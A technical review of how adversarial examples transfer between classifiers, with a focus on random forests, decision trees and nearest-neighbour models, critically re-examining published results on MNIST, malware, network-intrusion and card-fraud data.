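At ε = 5, every MNIST target that has a gradient misclassified every test digit under white-box attack. Transferred examples were almost as effective, with error rates of 83% between the weakly regularised SVMs, whose gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.14, and 100% between the strongly regularised ones, whose cosine similarity was 0.88. Perturbations this large hide the effect of alignment and can turn some digits into others.

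The choice of budget can reverse a comparison. *FlyHack* (2026) tests 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of its neurons, alongside six convolutional networks. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14 with one another, compared with −0.08 for convolutional networks of the same size. The fly models transferred more at a fixed budget (61% against 50%), but less when the experimenters scaled each perturbation to a threshold specific to its source (15% against 29%). The results for the convolutional networks rest on only 24 outcomes, so neither ordering is secure. Still, the convolutional networks' 50% transfer at a slightly negative average cosine suggests that this average alone may not predict success.

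### Curved losses

The formula uses gradients at the unaltered input and assumes that the loss continues in a straight line. A second-order approximation adds a curvature term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g + ½ δ · Hδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. Doubling δ doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more for larger perturbations.

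A white-box attack is normally at least as strong as a transferred one, but curvature can also make it weaker. This happened with a network that Papernot and colleagues trained on weak adversarial examples. Examples crafted on a substitute fooled the network more often than examples crafted on the network itself.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on the probability of transfer that combines alignment and curvature. The bound increases with the cosine between the two models' gradients and decreases as the source's loss becomes more curved. It also depends on both models' clean errors and on how often the attack fools its own source. Because it uses the least aligned input in the data, the bound can fall below zero for weakly aligned models, and then it guarantees nothing. It is mainly useful for separating two effects that regularisation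 may have on a source.

The two effects can work against each other in adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made with a chosen budget. Zhang and colleagues found that as this budget grew, the source's curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while its alignment with ordinary targets declined steadily. The transfer rate first rose and then fell.

Jiang and Chen (*The Scissors Effect*, 2026) found the same pattern when they varied only the training budget of one architecture, ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a different kind of network, Swin-B, 41.2% of the time. Success rose to 88.4% when the source was trained with a budget of 0.5/255, then fell to 44.4% at 8/255.

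The 2019 advice to choose strongly regularised sources needs qualifying, because the type of regularisation and the size of the attack also matter. Zhang and colleagues penalised the size of the source's input gradients, using CIFAR-10 photographs and a DenseNet-121 target. The penalty lowered transfer from 70.7% to 63.7% at an attack budget of 4/255 but raised it from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255. Training on composite images, made by pasting a patch of one photograph into another, reduced transfer much more. At the strongest setting, it cut transfer to a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 19.5% at 8/255.

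When the loss is curved, alignment also changes during the attack. Jiang and Chen studied a common variant of the attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step. For each image, they measured how the variant changed the cosine between the signs of the surrogate and target gradients, and whether it changed the outcome of the attack. The change in alignment at the unaltered image did not predict the change in outcome for any of eight pairs of models. The change averaged over the attack's ten steps did predict it for all eight, but the median correlation was only 0.22. Alignment at the starting point may therefore help explain differences between models without predicting which images will transfer.

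### Alignment between large image networks

On ImageNet, gradient alignment seems to depend more on training method than on architecture. Wang and colleagues reduced each gradient to a map of −1, 0 and +1, with zeros where the gradient was negligible, and compared the maps of different networks. The similarity between maps was positive among adversarially trained networks, but close to zero when one or both networks were ordinary.

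Transfer followed the same pattern. With a budget of 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 always fooled that network. They fooled ordinary networks of three other designs only 2.8% of the time on average, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Among four adversarially trained networks of different designs, the error from transferred examples was 10% to 32% of the target's white-box error. Similarly, in the smaller MNIST experiment, two linear SVMs with weak regularisation had less in common than a linear SVM and a network with strong regularisation.

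*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that adversarially trained targets aligned better with adversarially trained sources than with ordinary ones, even across architectures. Using adversarially trained sources raised attack success by an average of 6.49 percentage points. *RobustBlack* lists MNIST as the largest image dataset previously used to test the gradient-similarity explanation, so these later experiments extend the testing to much larger models.

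*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models also transfer across many families of network, and it recommends using such models as sources when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. As with Jiang and Chen's results, the benefit probably depends on how strong the adversarial training was.

### Models without gradients

A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The formula is a linear approximation, so it misses the jumps and predicts no rise in loss. The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the tree's is undefined. Yet the random forests in the 2019 study misclassified 47% to 57% of the transferred digits at ε = 2.

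Wang and colleagues developed a substitute for measuring gradient alignment between purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it and may have no usable gradient. They added random noise to the image several times and mapped how each pixel of the purifier's output responded. The maps were similar for all pairs of purifiers, and adversarial examples transferred well between many of the pairs. But the maps mainly show where the output remains sensitive to noise, not which direction of change would harm the classifier. Two purifiers can therefore have similar maps even if an attacker would need to change the same pixels in opposite directions.

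## Decision trees and random forests as targets

A tree's output jumps wherever an input crosses a threshold, and some thresholds lie so close to ordinary inputs that almost any change crosses them. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues describe an example from a tree they trained to tell 8s from 9s. One node tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If it was, the tree labelled the digit 8, and otherwise 9. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the label from 9 to 8.

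MNIST stores brightness in 256 levels about 0.004 apart, so the node's threshold of 0.002, halfway between black and the darkest grey, tested whether the pixel was exactly black. This test can work very well on unaltered digits. If ink hardly ever reaches a pixel in 9s but often does in 8s, the presence of any ink may separate the two classes better than a threshold in the middle of the range. The training algorithm chooses a threshold only by how well it sorts the training images. Unlike SVM training, it does not favor a wide margin between the threshold and those images.

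An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036. That is 18 times the node's threshold of 0.002, so a budget of 0.06 would be enough to raise every black pixel above it.

### Dense and sparse changes

An attack touches an input's path through a tree if it alters at least one of the features tested along the way. Suppose the attack alters a share s of all features, and the path tests d different features that have no connection with the attacker's choice. The probability of touching the path is then

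1 − (1 − s)ᵈ

An L2 attack on a digit would change nearly every pixel, but clipping cancels perhaps half of the changes to black pixels, so s is about 0.5. In the same study's Android test, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, so s is at most 0.006.

| Features tested on the path | Half of 784 pixels altered | 30 of 5,000 features altered | 5 of 5,000 features altered |
|---|---|---|---|
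| 8 | 99.6% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| 59 | over 99.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% |

Demontis and colleagues limited the depth of one of their digit forests to 8 and that of one of their malware forests to 59.

Altering a feature on an input's path through a tree changes the label only if the new value crosses the feature's threshold and the new leaf carries a different label. The first condition is easy to meet on digit images, where the thresholds are close to black. When features are either present or absent, adding one always crosses the threshold. The calculation also treats the attacker's choice of features as random, whereas a real attack alters the features that matter most to the source model, and trees probably test those features more often than others.

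Voting widens the gap between dense and sparse attacks. If a forest of 30 trees decides by majority and the trees err independently, a 30% error rate per tree gives the forest an error rate of 0.6%, while 70% per tree gives 98%. Real trees tend to make the same mistakes, so voting changes the error rate less in both cases.

### Forests on handwritten digits

The 2019 study tested two forests of 30 trees on its 8s and 9s, one with trees of unlimited depth and one with trees limited to a depth of 8. Each misclassified 2% of the unaltered digits. The table compares them with the study's other ten targets, using the sources trained on all of their digits.

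| L2 budget | Average error, forests | Range for forests, over ten sources | Average error, other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43–54% | 11% |
| 2 | 53% | 47–57% | 48% |
| 5 | 63% | 51–78% | 92% |

The forests failed first, then got worse only slowly. At a budget of 1, the choice of source made little difference. Sources trained on a fifth of the digits gave almost the same range, 42% to 54%.

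With two classes of about equal size, a forest would have an error of about 50% if it gave every digit the same label or chose labels at random. An attack that succeeds on both classes makes the forest label 8s as 9s and 9s as 8s, so the error approaches 100%, as it did for most of the other targets at a budget of 5.

The node with the 0.002 threshold suggests how the forests could label nearly every image the same. Brightening its pixel turns a 9 into an 8 but leaves an 8 unchanged. If most of the influential nodes worked this way, the forests would get nearly every 9 wrong and nearly every 8 right, whichever source the attacker used. This is a guess, because Demontis and colleagues do not report errors separately for the two digits.

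Weaknesses that the forests share with the source SVM can explain only a small part of their errors at this perturbation budget. The white-box attack made a strongly regularised RBF SVM misclassify 10% of the digits. Examples crafted on an SVM with the same settings made the forests misclassify 53% and 54%, so at least four-fifths of the forests' errors were probably on digits that the source SVM still classified correctly.

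At a budget of 5, the source mattered more. Examples from the strongly regularised RBF SVM caused 78% and 75% error on the two forests, while those from the weakly regularised ridge classifier caused 51% on both. The best sources for forests were also the best for the other targets. These results are better evidence of transfer, although changes this large can also alter what a digit looks like.

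Limiting tree depth gave no protection at a budget of 1, where the shallower forest had an average error of 51% and the deeper one 49%. The limit shortens the paths but does not move the thresholds away from black.

The study did not test the forests on random noise. If its explanation is right, noise of the same size would push black pixels over the same thresholds and cause much of the same error. Resetting every pixel below, say, 0.05 to black before classification would also test the explanation. If the error then fell back to near 2%, faint grey in the background would be the cause. Near-black thresholds may also be why the single tree was the most vulnerable target in the 2016 matrix. A forest that uses descriptors computed from the image instead of raw pixels would not necessarily have such thresholds.

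### Forests on Android malware

On the Drebin apps, forests were by far the hardest targets to fool. They missed 5% of the malware before the attack and 4% to 7%, depending on the source, when the attacker added up to five features. With up to 30 added features, they missed 2% to 15%, averaging 8%, compared with 61% for the other targets. The strongly regularised RBF SVM was again the best source, raising the forests' miss rates to 15% and 13%. Examples from the weakly regularised ridge classifier lowered the rates below the original 5%, to 3% and 2%, so the added features made some of the malware easier to recognise.

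Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference from the digits to the number of features altered, since an attack that adds only a few is unlikely to affect every tree in a forest. The calculation above supports this, but the two tests differ in other ways too. The app features are binary, so they have no thresholds just above an ordinary value that a slight change could cross. The Android figures also count only malware classified as legitimate, so the miss rate would have stayed low if the added features had pushed the forests towards calling everything malware. The study does not show how the same additions would affect legitimate apps. An attack on digits that changed only a few pixels would help to separate these explanations.

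### Malware, network traffic and card fraud

Three recent studies report much higher rates for forests that classify tables of numbers. Alevcan and colleagues attacked a forest that detects malicious Windows programs. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked a forest that sorts network connections into normal traffic and 11 kinds of attack. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, attacked a forest that flags fraudulent card payments.

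| | Windows malware | Network traffic | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Neural network | Neural network | Logistic regression |
| Inputs counted | 1,195 files | 246,283 connections | 36 frauds that had fooled the source |
| Forest's error before the attack | 11.8% | 0.02% | About 5% of frauds missed |
| L∞ budget | 0.01–0.20 standard deviations | 0.01–0.10 standard deviations | 2.2 units, features not rescaled |
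| Forest's error under attack | 16.0–52.9% | 72.0–73.4% | 94% |
| Could the altered records exist? | Not checked | Probably not | Unknown |
| Random noise of similar size | Not tested | Tested, results not published | Not tested |

**Windows malware.** The forest had 200 trees with a maximum depth of 15, and read 30 features of each file, such as its size and the number of functions it imports. The source network classified 74% of the test files correctly. FGSM caused more errors than PGD at all eight budgets:

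| Budget | Forest's error, FGSM | Forest's error, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The paper reports a p-value below 0.002 for the difference, but the test treats the eight budgets as separate experiments. All eight use the same files, forest and network, so the result may not hold for another pair of models.

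Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same reversal in attacks on a neural network and traced it to PGD's step size. On one network traffic dataset, PGD with steps of 0.01 left the neural network with an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 71.3% for FGSM. With steps of 0.05, PGD became the stronger attack, lowering accuracy to 67.9%. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD could use only a third of the largest budget, 0.30. This suggests that the short steps limit PGD at large budgets, whereas the paper says they fail at small ones.

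That cannot have happened in the malware study, where each step was a quarter of the budget, so ten steps were more than enough to reach the limit. The smaller overall size of PGD's changes and overfitting to the source are both still possible causes.

The forest's error under FGSM levelled off at about 53%, and about half of the files were malicious. The published precision and recall at a budget of 0.15 imply that the forest flagged roughly half of the malicious files and half of the harmless ones. The attack had made its labels about as useful as random guesses but had not reversed them. The paper also reports that the forest still scored a malicious file higher than a harmless one 72% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with such poor labels.

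Alevcan and colleagues changed the features directly and did not turn the results back into working programs. FGSM can shift a yes-or-no property, such as whether a file carries a digital signature, by a fraction of its range. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound.

**Network traffic.** In the test by Raj and colleagues, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM at the smallest budget, 0.01, and hardly changed at larger ones. The source network, which the paper calls convolutional although its layers are fully connected, misclassified only 4.5% of the same altered connections. At least about 94% of the forest's errors were therefore on connections that the source classified correctly.

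The forest may have been labelling almost everything as normal traffic. Normal connections made up 26.9% of the test set, so a forest that labelled every connection normal would have had an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms across the classes, of about 0.114. The published scores lie between 0.112 and 0.118, except for 0.139 under PGD at the largest budget. However, the paper says that the forest also failed almost completely at classifying normal traffic, whereas a forest that labelled everything normal would have classified all of that traffic correctly.

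The features, which include each connection's ID and the time it took place, could help explain such a sudden collapse. A forest could use the time to learn when the dataset's creators ran each kind of attack, and a slight shift in that time might then move a connection out of the right period. This would also help explain the near-perfect accuracy on unaltered traffic.

Raj and colleagues added random noise to the test data, with standard deviations equal to the three attack budgets, but they do not give the resulting accuracies. Their table of recommendations marks the forest as unsuitable where the data may shift, which suggests that it did badly on the noisy data. They are also inconsistent about how realistic the attacks are. They first describe the attacks' changes as ones an attacker could plausibly make to the timing, size or number of packets, but later say that both attacks produce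 broken packets.

Fok and colleagues report that 94% of adversarial card frauds transferred from a logistic regression to a random forest, a rate that counts only the frauds that escaped the logistic regression. They applied FGSM to frauds that the logistic regression had caught. After this, 36 escaped it, and 34 of those also escaped the forest. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%.

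The forest may have missed some of the 34 even before they were altered. The paper's table of the forest's results shows that it caught all 96 frauds in the test set, but the text gives its recall as 0.95. The table's headings are probably swapped. If the test set contained 101 frauds and the forest caught 96, its recall would be 0.95, and the logistic regression's drop in recall from 0.92 to 0.56 would equal exactly 36 frauds. The forest would then have missed five frauds before the attack. If all five were among the 34, the attack would have fooled the forest on 29 of 36, or 81%.

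The raw transfer rate is unknown, because the frauds that the logistic regression still detected were never tested on the forest. There were about 57 of these, and raising the budget above 2.2 did not reduce their number. This is odd, since a large enough FGSM step should flip a linear model's prediction for every one of them. One possible cause is that the computer rounds a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero and leaves the payment unchanged.

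A budget of 2.2 is also very large for most of these features. All except the time and the amount are principal components, which are mixtures of the original payment details. For the last few components, 2.2 is several standard deviations, while for the time it is only 2.2 seconds. In the one example the paper prints, the attack moved several extreme values much closer to zero, such as −3.53 to −1.33 and −2.50 to −0.30. If such extreme values marked the payment as fraud, the altered version looks more ordinary, and it is reasonable for a forest to classify it as legitimate. Because the bank did not disclose the original details, nobody outside it can tell whether any real payment would produce the altered values.

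### Random changes and directed ones

Rajhans and Khawarev come closest to making the missing comparison with noise, although they attacked the trees directly instead of transferring examples to them. They trained random forests and XGBoost on phishing addresses and three sets of network traffic. They then tested each model with perturbation budgets of up to 0.30 standard deviations and averaged its accuracy over the budgets.

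One of the paper's attacks, ZOO, estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and measuring the change in the model's output. XGBoost's output rarely changes in response, so the estimates contain little information and, according to the paper, the attack becomes close to random. Another of the attacks, Square Attack, tries random changes to groups of features and keeps those that raise the loss.

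| Data | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98.0% | 36.2% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 88.6% | 29.9% | 80.6% | 18.4% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 97.3% | 46.0% | 67.9% | 48.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 99.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Some of XGBoost's apparent resistance to ZOO may be because ZOO barely changed the input. ZOO moves each feature according to the sign of its estimated slope, and a feature whose estimate is exactly zero may not move at all. ZOO is therefore not a proper test of random noise. If its changes to the input had been random and of full size, XGBoost's resistance would have shown that boosted trees are fragile only to well-chosen small changes.

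Forests trained on tabular data are not always as brittle as the one in Raj and colleagues' traffic study, whose accuracy collapsed at a perturbation budget of 0.01. On phishing data, a forest kept an average accuracy of 79.3% against a search that could query it 150 times per input, with budgets up to 0.3.

### Which sources fool trees on tabular data

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the choice of source matters a great deal, which would be unexpected if trees failed simply because any change disturbs them. The attack followed rules about which combinations of values are possible, 9 for the credit data and 14 for the phishing data, so its records are more plausible than those in the three studies above. The table shows the recall of each target, averaged over five runs. A lower figure means a more successful attack. RLN, VIME and STG are neural networks designed for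 tabular data.

| Source | Forest, credit | XGBoost, credit | Forest, phishing | XGBoost, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 67.9% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% | 76.3% | 57.0% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 80.5% | 72.9% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 16.3% |

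On the credit data, adversarial examples made for VIME and RLN lowered the forest's recall more than a direct attack on the forest, which left recall at 27.5%. The attack on a neural network uses a form of PGD and then a genetic search. A forest has no usable gradient, so the attack on it uses only the search, which is also designed to keep changes small. The networks' examples may therefore contain larger changes within the same budget. Transferred examples were not more effective on every dataset, since the direct attack was much stronger on the phishing data.

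STG was a poor source on the credit data, probably because the attack hardly worked on STG itself, where recall fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%. Trees were not especially good sources for other trees. Examples from XGBoost left the forest's recall on credit applications at 39.2%, well above the figures for examples from VIME and RLN.

The same adversarial examples can also affect random forests and XGBoost very differently. On the intensive-care records, examples generated using TabNet, another neural network for tabular data, cut the forest's recall from 49.3% to 11.9% but XGBoost's only from 80.4% to 67.4%. Examples generated using RLN barely lowered the forest's recall on these records, to 46.9%.

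Differences this large between sources suggest that the direction of the change matters. But the study altered only positive cases and compared the results only with unaltered data, so it can't rule out that the forest classifies any sufficiently unusual record as negative. In that case recall would also fall steeply, and the sources that produced the most unusual records would appear most effective. Altering negative cases as well, as Demontis and colleagues did with both digits, would show whether the forest does this.

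## Nearest-neighbour classifiers as targets

In the 2016 matrix, the nearest-neighbour classifier was among the most resistant targets and the decision tree was the most vulnerable. The way a nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances explains this difference better than a missing gradient does, since neither classifier has a gradient.

### The condition for changing the label

Take a classifier that uses k = 1 and Euclidean distance. Let x be a correctly classified input, a a training point of the same class, b a training point of another class, and d the perturbation. The altered input x + d is closer to b than to a when

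‖x + d − b‖² < ‖x + d − a‖²

Expanding both sides gives

‖x − b‖² + 2d·(x − b) + ‖d‖² < ‖x − a‖² + 2d·(x − a) + ‖d‖²

The squared length of the perturbation, ‖d‖², appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

d · (b − a) > ½ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²)

The right-hand side is fixed before the attack begins. The left-hand side depends on how far the perturbation moves the input in the direction from a to b. The input is misclassified only if some b satisfies this condition against every training point of the correct class, because the label stays the same if even one of those points is the nearest.

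Suppose images have four pixels. Image a is all black, and image b is black except for a white first pixel. The input x has a first pixel of 0.2 and is otherwise black, so its squared distance is 0.04 to a and 0.64 to b. To bring x closer to b than to a, the perturbation d must therefore satisfy d·(b − a) > 0.3. Suppose a neural network trained on the same task has a gradient that gives all four pixels equal weight.

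| Perturbation | Change to the four pixels | L2 size | d·(b − a) | Squared distance to a | Squared distance to b | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards b | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | b |
| Along the network's gradient | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | a |
| Last three pixels only | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 3.04 | 3.64 | a |

The first two perturbations have the same length, but only the one that points towards b changes the label. The network's perturbation makes an angle of 60 degrees with b − a, so it would need a length of 0.6 to change the label, twice the minimum of 0.3. The last perturbation is more than four times as long as the others but does not change the label, because it adds 3 to both squared distances.

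The same attack fails if the training set also contains a′, a point of the correct class with pixel values of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. This point starts much farther from x than a does, at a squared distance of 0.18. But its squared distance from the altered image is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for b, so the label stays correct. The attacker would have to raise the first pixel by more than 0.46 to bring the image closer to b than to a′.

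The perturbation's length still matters. A perturbation cannot change the label if it is shorter than half the difference between x's distance to the nearest point of another class and x's distance to the nearest point of its own class. In the example with a and b alone, this bound is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. A very long perturbation can also bring the input close to training points that were originally far from it.

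The condition also makes it possible to find the smallest successful change exactly. Each training point has a Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to that point than to any other training point. The condition is linear in d, so the cells have flat sides. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) compute the shortest move from x into each cell with a different label, then take the shortest of these. For k = 1, this requires solving at most one optimisation problem per training point. For larger k, the number of regions grows roughly as the kth power of the number of training points, so they search only the regions around nearby points.

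### Why a network's perturbations miss

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give the same explanation for MNIST images. Attacks on networks and logistic regression alter many pixels, including many that are dark in most images of both classes. Brightening such a pixel moves the image farther from the training images of both classes, so the nearest neighbour may not change. In the condition above, b − a is zero at that pixel, so the change contributes nothing. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, and much of an FGSM step falls on those background pixels.

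The perturbations in the 2016 matrix were probably large enough to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier if they had pointed in the right direction. With ε = 0.25, their L2 norm was between about 3.2 and 4.7. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), the smallest successful perturbation had an average L2 norm of 2.48 for a classifier that separates MNIST 3s from 5s using 1,000 training images of each. The 2016 classifier had ten classes and 50,000 training images, so its average would differ, but the comparison suggests that direction mattered more than size.

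Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make the argument geometrically, treating each class of real data as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In one experiment, the two classes were concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. The circles lay in a plane, and networks became easier to fool as the experimenters added dimensions in which every data point was zero. With 1 to 500 dimensions perpendicular to the circles, between 88% and 97% of FGSM perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of a perpendicular direction.

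In a high-dimensional space, most directions perpendicular to a circle lead out of the plane that contains both circles. A move out of that plane adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it doesn't change which point is nearest. The nearest-neighbour classifier kept essentially perfect accuracy on the networks' examples. However, the circles are 2 units apart and densely sampled, so almost no perturbation shorter than 1 could have fooled this classifier, whatever its direction. Its accuracy at those sizes therefore reflects its general resistance to attacks as well as the ineffective directions of the networks' perturbations.

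### Direct attacks and transferred ones

Wang and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier both directly and through substitute models. They used three datasets: MNIST 1s and 7s; a subset of the Abalone data, which has very noisy labels; and "halfmoon", a synthetic set of points in two crescents. The direct attack finds b, the closest training point to the input x with a different label, and moves x towards b by a chosen L2 distance. (The printed formula has the sign reversed and would move x away from b, but in the examples shown, a 1 gains a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7, which is consistent with moving towards b.) This attack is simple but not optimal. If a is the training point nearest to x, the shortest path across the boundary between a and b runs parallel to b − a, which is generally not the direction from x to b.

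The black-box attacks used substitutes, each trained on a separate set of examples as large as the target's training set. The kernel substitute was a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, like the one Papernot and colleagues attacked. The others were logistic regression, a neural network and a decision tree. The table shows how often each substitute gave the same label as the target on unaltered test data.

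| Substitute | Halfmoon | MNIST, 1 or 7 | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 95.5% | 99.3% | 72.6% |
| Logistic regression | 87.2% | 99.0% | 63% |
| Neural network | 94.4% | 99.1% | 68.6% |
| Decision tree | 96.4% | 97.8% | 64.1% |

On MNIST, the kernel substitute produced the most effective examples, while those from logistic regression and the network had little effect. Yet these three substitutes agreed with the target almost equally often, on 99.0% to 99.3% of test images. This is evidence that agreement on ordinary inputs does not predict transfer, and it is clearer than the evidence from the earlier experiments on substitutes. The tree's examples also had little effect, because they often changed only one or two pixels. With brightness between 0 and 1, changing two pixels can shift the difference between an image's squared distances to two training images by at most 4.

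The kernel substitute's success shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers do not resist transfer from every source. An attack on this substitute moves an image of a 1 towards the 7s. The substitute and the target shared no training images, so the attack did not depend on the exact points the target had stored. The size of the change probably does not explain the success on its own, because the network's examples used changes of the same length but worked less well.

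On halfmoon, where each input has only two features, the network's examples were as effective as the kernel's. An attack on a network has few useless directions in which to push a two-dimensional input. This also helps explain why nearest neighbours failed in the SecML tutorial.

On Abalone, attacks through substitutes were generally less effective than direct attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy labels make the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary too intricate for the substitutes to copy. Noise can therefore make a classifier harder to fool through a substitute, even though it also makes direct attacks easier.

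The paper plots accuracy against perturbation size for all these attacks but does not list the values, so readers can rank the attacks more reliably than they can estimate exact transfer rates. Its sample images use an L2 budget of 3. According to the paper, successful attacks at that budget make the digits' class ambiguous even to people.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured transfer from an adversarially trained MNIST network to a nearest-neighbour classifier. An iterated form of FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.5 reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. Because the network misclassified every image, the 22% error is both the raw and the conditional transfer rate. It includes digits that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The classifier's resistance is strong for such a large budget, which would let an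 attacker erase any digit by turning every pixel mid-grey.

They also attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, by repeatedly moving each image away from neighbours of its own class and towards neighbours of other classes. This fooled the classifier but not the adversarially trained network. Many of the altered images had begun to look like another digit. The network labelled one of them a 0 with 91% confidence, although according to the paper most people would read it as an 8. The network's unchanged answers on such images are therefore poor evidence of robustness, and the nearest-neighbour classifier's changed answers may be reasonable.

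These experiments give good evidence that nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST pixels resist adversarial examples transferred from networks, but much weaker evidence that they resist direct attack. An average change of 2.48 is somewhat larger than the 1.6 to 1.8 that fooled Szegedy and colleagues' sigmoid networks, but those attacks had to produce a specific wrong label, which usually takes a larger change than producing any wrong label.

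### The number of neighbours

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of neighbours k, the distance an attacker must move an input to change its label shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This holds at every input where both labels are possible, even if one is much more common there than the other. At these inputs, any protection from using a vote among several neighbours instead of relying on one therefore disappears as the training set grows.

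Suppose that 10% of the training points around x have the less common label, scattered at random. With k = 1, a spot near x has a 10% chance of taking that label. With k = 5, at least three of the five neighbours must have it, which happens 0.86% of the time. But as the training set grows, more separate groups of five neighbours fit within any given distance of x. With 500 such groups, there is a 98.6% chance that the less common label has a majority in at least one, in which case an attacker can change the classification by moving x to that spot.

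The result changes if k grows with the training set. Wang and colleagues show that when k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of training points, the classifier's robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, k would need to be about 174 for 2,000 halfmoon points and about 20,600 for 50,000 MNIST images. Each digit has only about 5,000 training images, so at least three-quarters of the votes would come from images of other digits. The theorem explains why a small k can fail, but it does not give a practical value of k for images.

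When labels are noisy, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is vulnerable to direct attacks, but those attacks may not transfer from a substitute. The places where the less common label wins depend on which noisy points are in the training set, so a substitute trained on other data would not be expected to have them in the same positions. Where the labels are certain, even k = 1 can be robust. An input is safe from any change shorter than r if the true label is the same everywhere within 2r + Δ of it and some training point lies within Δ of it.

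In the tests on 3s and 5s, using more neighbours made the classifier only modestly more robust. The smallest changes that Sitawarin and Wagner found averaged 2.97 for k = 3 and 3.09 for k = 5, compared with the exact minimum of 2.48 for k = 1. Part of this increase may come from the attack instead of the classifier. Their gradient-based method takes about five minutes, compared with 30 hours for the exact one, but at k = 1 it found changes averaging 2.75, 11% above the minimum. The changes found by this method grew by 13% from k = 1 to k = 5. Their earlier attack overestimated the minimum at k = 1 by 39%, which shows how easily a weak attack can make nearest-neighbour classifiers look robust.

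### Distance, dimension and training points

The cancellation of ‖d‖² depends on Euclidean distance, but other measures have a similar property. With L1 distance, brightening a pixel that is equally dark in a and b adds the same amount to both distances. With cosine similarity, both similarities are divided by the altered input's length, so that length doesn't affect which is larger.

L∞ distance lacks this protection because it counts only the largest difference in any one pixel. In the four-pixel example, turning the last three pixels white puts the image at an L∞ distance of 1 from both a and b, so the classifier cannot use distance to choose between them. Yang and colleagues point out that when features are either present or absent, any two different inputs are at an L∞ distance of 1, so the distance does not measure how similar they are.

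The classifier's distance measure is separate from the norm that limits the attacker. Against a classifier with Euclidean distance, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise d·(b − a) by at most ε times the L2 distance between a and b. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can raise it by up to ε times their L1 distance, which can be much larger when the two images differ in many pixels. A classifier that resists attacks under one norm therefore may not resist them under another.

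The robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier depends more on the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, than on the number of pixels. Adding pixels that are the same in every training image gives an attacker nothing to exploit. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Amsaleg and colleagues had proved under certain assumptions that robustness is negatively correlated with intrinsic dimension.

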